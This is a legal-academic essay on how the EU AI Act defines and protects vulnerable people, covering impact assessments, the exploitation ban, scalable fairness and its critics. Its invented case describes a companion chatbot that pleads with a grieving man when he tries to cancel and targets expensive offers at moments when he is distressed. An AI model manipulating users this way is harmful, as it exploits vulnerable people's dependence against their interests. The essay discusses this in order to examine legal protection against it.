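Article 27 doesn't explain how to judge the severity of an impact on someone's rights. Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, propose a method. They argue that a right is either violated or not, but that interference with it comes in degrees. Staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with their private life, and filming them in their living room interferes much more. Since they define vulnerability as a higher risk to fundamental rights, measuring severity is also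 part of measuring vulnerability. (They leave likelihood aside, because they think existing methods handle it better.)

They assess severity in three ways, and vulnerability matters in all of them:

- **The law.** A breach can weigh more if there is a clear imbalance between the parties, particularly if the stronger one has violated a duty of care. Their examples include employees, pupils, patients and people dealing with border control.
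- **Perception.** Assessors should find out how serious the breach seems to society, to the groups affected and to individuals, with special attention to groups that have been marginalised.
- **Consequences.** These include lost money and time, damage to health and relationships, and whether anyone can undo the harm. Assessors should also check who is affected. In an example Malgieri and Santos take from the Danish Institute for Human Rights, a product harms five people in a hundred, which is more worrying if the five are always women who defend human rights.

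This works quite well for the woman on housing benefit. If the municipality wrongly stops a payment of only a few hundred euros, she may lose her flat, and a later refund won't get it back. Perception is less useful in her case, because she can't object to a score she has never heard of. Malgieri and Santos cite a warning from the same institute that people may not know about an impact on their rights.

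Assessors using this method rate each factor as low, medium or high, then judge the case as a whole without a formula. This suits the subject, but it leaves open how much each source of vulnerability must contribute before a risk counts as high, a question Winau raised about Malgieri's 2023 book. The same fact can also count several times. The claimant's poverty increases the municipality's power over her, affects how she experiences a home visit and makes any loss worse, so two careful assessors could easily reach different results.

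Lasek-Markey and Hogan think this method would solve many of the technical problems with impact assessments. They also see a conceptual problem, because assessments tend to consider one right at a time and struggle with overlapping disadvantages. EU case law has a similar weakness. In a series of cases about Muslim women dismissed for wearing headscarves at work, the Court of Justice refused to recognise discrimination on the combined grounds of religion and gender. An assessor who checked the effects on women and on Muslims separately could miss a problem that affects only Muslim women.

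Lasek-Markey and Hogan's remedy combines intersectionality, the idea that overlapping disadvantages can produce a distinct form of discrimination, with Fineman's theory of vulnerability. Intersectionality fits Article 27 better, because it helps deployers identify affected groups more precisely, as the article requires them to do. Fineman's theory helps them less, since it treats everyone as vulnerable. Lasek-Markey and Hogan themselves note that the European Court of Human Rights applies the concept of vulnerability more narrowly, to marginalised groups. They are more persuasive when they argue that a good assessment could protect people in advance where the Court of Justice might not protect them afterwards.

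They also doubt that the assessments will be done well. The Act recommends involving the people affected but doesn't require it, so the municipality could complete its assessment without speaking to any claimants. The Act sets no explicit penalty for breaching Article 27.

### Supervision, voluntary codes and the delay

Under Article 79, a market surveillance authority that has good reason to think an AI system poses a risk must evaluate it, with particular attention to risks to vulnerable groups. If the system breaks the rules, the authority can order the company to correct or withdraw it. These powers extend beyond high-risk systems, so an authority could in principle examine the pensioners' chatbot, though fewer rules would apply to it. Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct under which companies, including the chatbot's provider, could agree to assess and prevent harm to vulnerable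 people.

The Act's general start date was originally 2 August 2026, but the high-risk rules have been postponed to December 2027 and August 2028. The official reasons are that technical standards, guidance and national authorities weren't ready in time, and that keeping the original date would have significantly raised the cost of compliance. The delay covers Articles 7, 9 and 27 but not Article 79. Authorities therefore already have to pay particular attention to vulnerable groups, but they can't yet enforce most of the duties that would protect them.

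Systems already in use can get more time. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. For systems intended for public authorities, the 2024 Act set a final deadline of August 2030. If the municipality buys its fraud-scoring software in 2027, the high-risk rules may not protect the claimant until that 2030 deadline.

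## Malgieri's proposed interpretation and the objections to it

Legislators amended the Act in 2026 without defining vulnerability, so for now a more consistent concept can only come from interpretation. Rebrean and Malgieri (2025) propose one in *Vulnerability in the EU AI Act*, which Rebrean, a doctoral researcher at Leiden, presented in June 2025 at the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The paper starts from the problem Malgieri had described a year earlier, that the Act's references to vulnerability are fragmented and ambiguous. According to Leiden University's *eLaw presents two papers on fairness and vulnerability in AI*, they use vulnerability theory to build a multi-layered framework that would fit the concept into the Act's risk classes and safeguards. They intend it to guide the bans, the requirements for high-risk systems and enforcement.

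In *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, including Rebrean and Malgieri, turn this work into a short definition. As in Malgieri's 2023 book, vulnerability is a heightened risk to fundamental rights due to an imbalance of power, here dependence on a stronger party. The level of risk also depends on the person's resilience, both personal and structural. Personal resilience includes skills and knowledge, such as being able to recognise a scam. Structural resilience comes from a person's surroundings, such as a platform that responds when users report abuse. The definition treats vulnerability as cumulative and as a sign that someone needs support, without implying that anything is wrong with them.

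The new definition is also wider than the Commission's notion, which Sekwenz and colleagues describe as susceptibility to influence on behaviour or decisions. Someone who resists every sales tactic can still be vulnerable under the new definition if she depends on a company that can seriously harm her.

### An illustration: a bereaved man and his chatbot

In this invented case, a 54-year-old man has lost his partner of nineteen years, whom he never married. Since the funeral, he has spent two or three hours every night talking to a companion chatbot that costs €20 a month. When he tries to cancel, it tells him how much it will miss him.

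He depends on the company for something he can't easily replace, because another app would have no record of the nineteen years he has described to this one. The company can raise the price, change the chatbot's personality overnight or use his confidences to sell him things. His privacy and mental health are at risk. He is more resilient because he has a steady job, knows that he is talking to software and gets a call from his sister on Sundays. But his doctor has a six-week waiting list, and the app has no time limit. He would become less vulnerable if his sister moved in for a month, even if the company changed nothing, and more vulnerable if the chatbot learned to message him at eleven at night, when he feels worst.

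The Commission's reading of the exploitation ban probably doesn't cover a lonely man whose partner has died if the couple never married, since it requires a legal status or membership of a vulnerable group and excludes loneliness. If they had married, he would be a widower, which is a legal status, and his lawyer could at least argue that the ban covers him. It is hard to see why his protection from a chatbot should depend on whether he was married.

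Interpretation could fix this, because recent bereavement is a definite situation with a clear beginning, and the Commission already accepts temporary situations such as unemployment. The Commission excludes loneliness because anyone can be lonely, but that reasoning would exclude unemployment too. An authority would still have to prove the other conditions of the ban. A chatbot isn't exploiting a bereaved man if it keeps him company and lets him leave when he wants to, but it might be if it pleads harder each time he tries to cancel and he comes to significant harm as a result.

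The high-risk rules don't help him at all, because companion chatbots aren't in Annex III. A better concept of vulnerability can't change that.

### Interpretation or amendment

The same limit applies across the Act. Authorities and courts can interpret vague words generously, but they can't add new ones, especially to a ban that carries heavy fines.

| Provision | Possible by interpretation | Needs an amendment |
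| --- | --- | --- |
| Definitions, Article 3 | Nothing, as there is no definition to interpret | A definition of vulnerability |
| Exploitation ban, Article 5(1)(b) | Treating more situations, such as bereavement, as a "specific social situation" | Adding imbalance of power as a source of vulnerability |
| High-risk list, Article 7 and Annex III | Giving imbalance of power more weight when adding uses | Adding a ninth area, such as companionship or gambling |
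| Risk management, Article 9(9) | Identifying "other vulnerable groups" from the context of use | Covering vulnerable individuals who belong to no group |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment, Article 27 | Describing how far the people affected depend on the deployer | Covering private employers in general |

Galli and Novelli (2024), in *The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act*, suggest two ways to start on the middle column. Courts could interpret the existing entries in Annex III using the relational criterion in Article 7, on the theory that those uses are listed partly because people depend on the deployer. The AI Office could also ask about disadvantaged groups in its guidance on Article 27. Both seem feasible and neither requires a new theory of the exploitation ban, but they would help the woman on housing benefit more than the bereaved man.

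### Scalable fairness

Malgieri presented a second paper at the same conference, *Scalable Fairness* (2025), which focuses on the stronger party. In it, he argues that duties of fairness should grow with the imbalance of power. He defines power as the exclusive or almost exclusive ability to satisfy or deny other people's fundamental needs and rights, so one can measure it by how much the weaker party depends on the stronger one. The definition draws on Fineman and on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who judges societies by what people are actually able to do and be.

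Malgieri divides relationships into five layers:

| Layer of fairness | Stronger party | Dependence | What fairness requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indifference | None, as between two pedestrians | None | Do no harm |
| Good faith | None, as in a contract between equals | Mutual | Respect each other's expectations |
| Fiduciary | A seller or professional | Low | Don't mislead, pressure, manipulate or discriminate |
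| Dignity | A dominant company, such as a very large platform | High | Protect users' fundamental rights, including from other users |
| Social justice | The state | Very high | Actively enforce fundamental rights |

He presents this as a way to organise and interpret existing law, and his evidence is that legal duties already increase with power. For example, under a scholars' draft of common European rules on private law, a contract term that two private individuals haven't negotiated is unfair only if it is part of one side's standard terms and significantly disadvantages the other. When a business contracts with a consumer, any term it introduces without negotiation is unfair if it significantly disadvantages the consumer. Malgieri also points out that the GDPR, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms) require impact assessments where power is greater.

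The AI Act fits this pattern less well than he suggests. Article 27 exempts most private employers, though they have much power over their staff. His five types of counterparty also omit employers, even though his definition of power would easily cover them and he criticised the exploitation ban for leaving out employees.

In practice, scalable fairness mainly changes what a company has to find out. To judge whether the bereaved man is vulnerable, the chatbot company would need to know about his partner's death and his sister's phone calls. But it could judge its own power from records such as the hours people spend on the app and the number who give up cancelling after the chatbot pleads with them. Using these records is less intrusive and would protect him even if he never mentioned the death.

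It is less clear which layer the company belongs to. If it is a small start-up, it counts as an ordinary seller, which mainly has to avoid deceiving or manipulating him. If his dependence decides the layer, it should have the duties of a dominant platform. Malgieri defines the layers by both the type of company and the degree of dependence, and here the two give different answers. Dependence seems the better test, since Malgieri uses it to measure power.

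In the dignity layer, he also wants companies to use empathy, meaning that they imagine the user's position and consider their social and cultural context. He doesn't expect companies to feel anything. They would use empathy to anticipate harm when designing a system, for instance during an impact assessment. The chatbot's designers would have to consider what their cancellation screen is like for someone in the first months of grief.

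Scalable fairness has little legal force under the AI Act itself. The Act sets out fairness as a general principle in Recital 27, which isn't binding, so an authority couldn't fine the chatbot company for breaching it. If courts accepted Malgieri's theory, it would probably help the bereaved man first through the GDPR's fairness principle and consumer law, which are binding.

### What other scholars think is missing

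Malgieri believes Article 7 of the Act already contains a good concept of vulnerability. But in *Vulnerability. Some Remarks on the Role of Vulnerability in the AI Act* (2024), Dadà traces the Act from the first draft to the final version and finds that the universal sense of vulnerability is almost absent from the text, and that the Act's focus on risk only partly makes up for this. That seems right as a description of the wording, but the absence may matter less in practice, because the manipulation ban protects everyone without calling them vulnerable.

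Teo (2025), in *Artificial intelligence, human vulnerability and multi-level resilience*, focuses more on how AI's inferences, predictions and generated content can worsen existing vulnerabilities and create new ones. Galli and Novelli apply a similar idea to the Act in detail. They point out that people depend on a benefits office whether or not it uses AI, so even Article 7 describes a relationship that exists without the technology. In their view, the Act should recognise that all interaction between humans and AI creates vulnerability, to a degree that depends on the system's purpose, context of use, autonomy, mode of interaction and appearance.

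This describes the bereaved man's situation better than Article 7 does. Grief made him vulnerable before he installed the app, but the app makes him more vulnerable by seeming to understand him when he is at home late at night. Galli and Novelli warn that people who become attached to such systems may neglect human relationships. They also doubt that the Act's transparency rule is enough, since it mainly requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI, which the bereaved man already knows.

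They propose treating interaction with AI as a "specific social situation" under the exploitation ban. They use an account from social psychology in which the elements of a social situation include goals, roles, rules, a setting and a way of speaking. A conversation with a chatbot has all of these. Providers and deployers would then have to assess how vulnerable the interaction makes people and reduce that vulnerability through design.

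The proposal is ingenious but hard to reconcile with the text. The ban lists social situations alongside age and disability, which people have before they use the system. If using AI were itself such a situation, the list would no longer exclude any user. The Commission's Guidelines, published later, also take a much narrower view.

### If everyone is vulnerable

Malgieri faces a version of the same problem because he also starts from universal vulnerability. An essay published in September 2025 on the website Transformative Private Law argues that the word becomes less precise if everyone is potentially vulnerable. It also argues that deciding whom to protect is a political choice, and that using a term that covers everybody obscures this choice without settling it. The essay counts 25 mentions of vulnerability in the AI Act and finds little overall logic in them. It concludes that the concept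 is particularly inadequate as the only criterion for deciding which groups need more protection.

This is a serious practical problem. A market surveillance authority with a dozen inspectors may have to decide whether to examine a municipality's fraud score or a companion chatbot first, and knowing that the people affected are vulnerable doesn't help it choose, because that is true in both cases. The essay also cites critics who fear that overusing the word "vulnerable" makes inequality harder to see. For example, the word would apply both to a well-paid engineer who can't stop checking her phone and to a woman about to lose her rent money.

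Research ethicists have debated this for years. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) recounts that Schroeder and Gefenas criticised the concept of vulnerability in 2009 as too vague to guide judgement and too broad to separate different risks. But it also reports Levine and colleagues' argument that labelling whole groups as vulnerable identifies people poorly too, partly because it restricts some who don't need protection.

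In the Oxford University Press article, Malgieri replies that dependence exposes people to greater risks in specific contexts and relationships. Those contexts can be compared, and scalable fairness gives a rough way to rank them. Under that ranking, the inspectors would start with the fraud score because people depend on the state more than on any company.

Infantino and Crea (2025), in *Digital Vulnerability for All*, similarly reply that vulnerability online is both universal and particular, so some people are more vulnerable than others. They cite the South American trade bloc Mercosur, which in 2019 required its members to recognise all consumers as structurally vulnerable and in 2021 required further measures for "hyper-vulnerable" ones. A law can therefore protect everyone and still give some people more protection. However, Mercosur goes back to a list to select the second group,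 defining it by age, health, and social, economic, ethnic or cultural circumstances.

Infantino and Crea also raise a problem for any theory centred on powerful institutions. Ordinary people can easily hurt each other online, for example through scams or revenge porn. A boy who spreads fake nude images of a classmate is neither her employer nor a gatekeeper of her rights. Scalable fairness addresses such harm only indirectly, through the platform's duty to protect users from one another.

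De Cristofaro (2026), in *Vulnerability and Juridical Will in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that the concept of vulnerability is open enough for courts and scholars to adapt it to very different settings. This is a fair point about courts, which decide each dispute on its facts, but that openness doesn't help an authority that has to set priorities in advance.

The reply based on degrees is therefore the best one. It works for anything an authority or company can do more or less of, such as inspecting systems or consulting the people affected, but much less well for a ban, which needs a threshold.

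### A ban needs clear limits

Because the fines for breaching the exploitation ban are so high, a company has to know before launch whether its product is legal. A relational concept of vulnerability makes this difficult, because many of the relevant facts are in the user's private life. A legal chatbot might become illegal when a user is bereaved, even if its words stay the same and the company hasn't heard about the death. A cautious company might screen its users for grief, which would mean collecting very sensitive data. Or it might turn bereaved people away, including those it would have helped.

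Careful assessors might also disagree. Sekwenz and colleagues built a step-by-step tool for assessing how very large platforms and search engines affect fundamental rights under the Digital Services Act. It asks assessors to record the personal and structural resilience of everyone affected, though its designers admit that this relies on assumptions. They tested an early version by having an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, play different institutions. The simulated compliance team rated a platform's infringement of the right to non-discrimination 2 ("minimal"), the simulated regulators rated it 3, and the simulated campaign group rated it 5 ("extreme"). This is weak evidence, as Sekwenz and colleagues acknowledge, since the model may only have acted out what such organisations are expected to think. But real companies and campaigners have incentives to disagree in the same way, and a fine shouldn't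 depend on which of them does the assessment.

Malgieri concedes in reply that the ban should be foreseeable, but he objects that its present wording isn't. This counts against defending that wording as certain, but it doesn't show that imbalances of power should be added.

A stronger reply, which isn't Malgieri's, is that authorities could interpret vulnerability broadly if they interpreted exploitation strictly. Galli and Novelli ask whether the ban requires a system to have information about someone's weakness and use it, or whether harm to a vulnerable person is enough. They distinguish between an advertising platform that detects users' money problems and floods them with high-interest loan offers, and a health app that recommends expensive treatments without considering what its users can afford. If the ban covered only systems like the advertising platform, companies wouldn't have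 to guess which of their users were grieving. The Commission's view that accidental harm mostly falls outside the ban gives this strict interpretation some support.

This reading has drawbacks. A system can learn to exploit grief without anyone programming it to, so companies would have to check what their models have learned, and authorities would need access to the evidence. The list would also remain closed, so covering employees would still require an amendment. Bello y Villarino expects litigation to clarify the ban over time, but the first companies to lose in court would be penalised before its meaning was clear.

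For the bereaved man, though, the strict reading would give sensible results. The app would be exploiting him if it detected from his messages that he was grieving and saved its most expensive subscription offer for the nights when he sounded worst. Offering every user the same subscription at the same price wouldn't count as exploitation, even if he bought it at three in the morning because he couldn't sleep.
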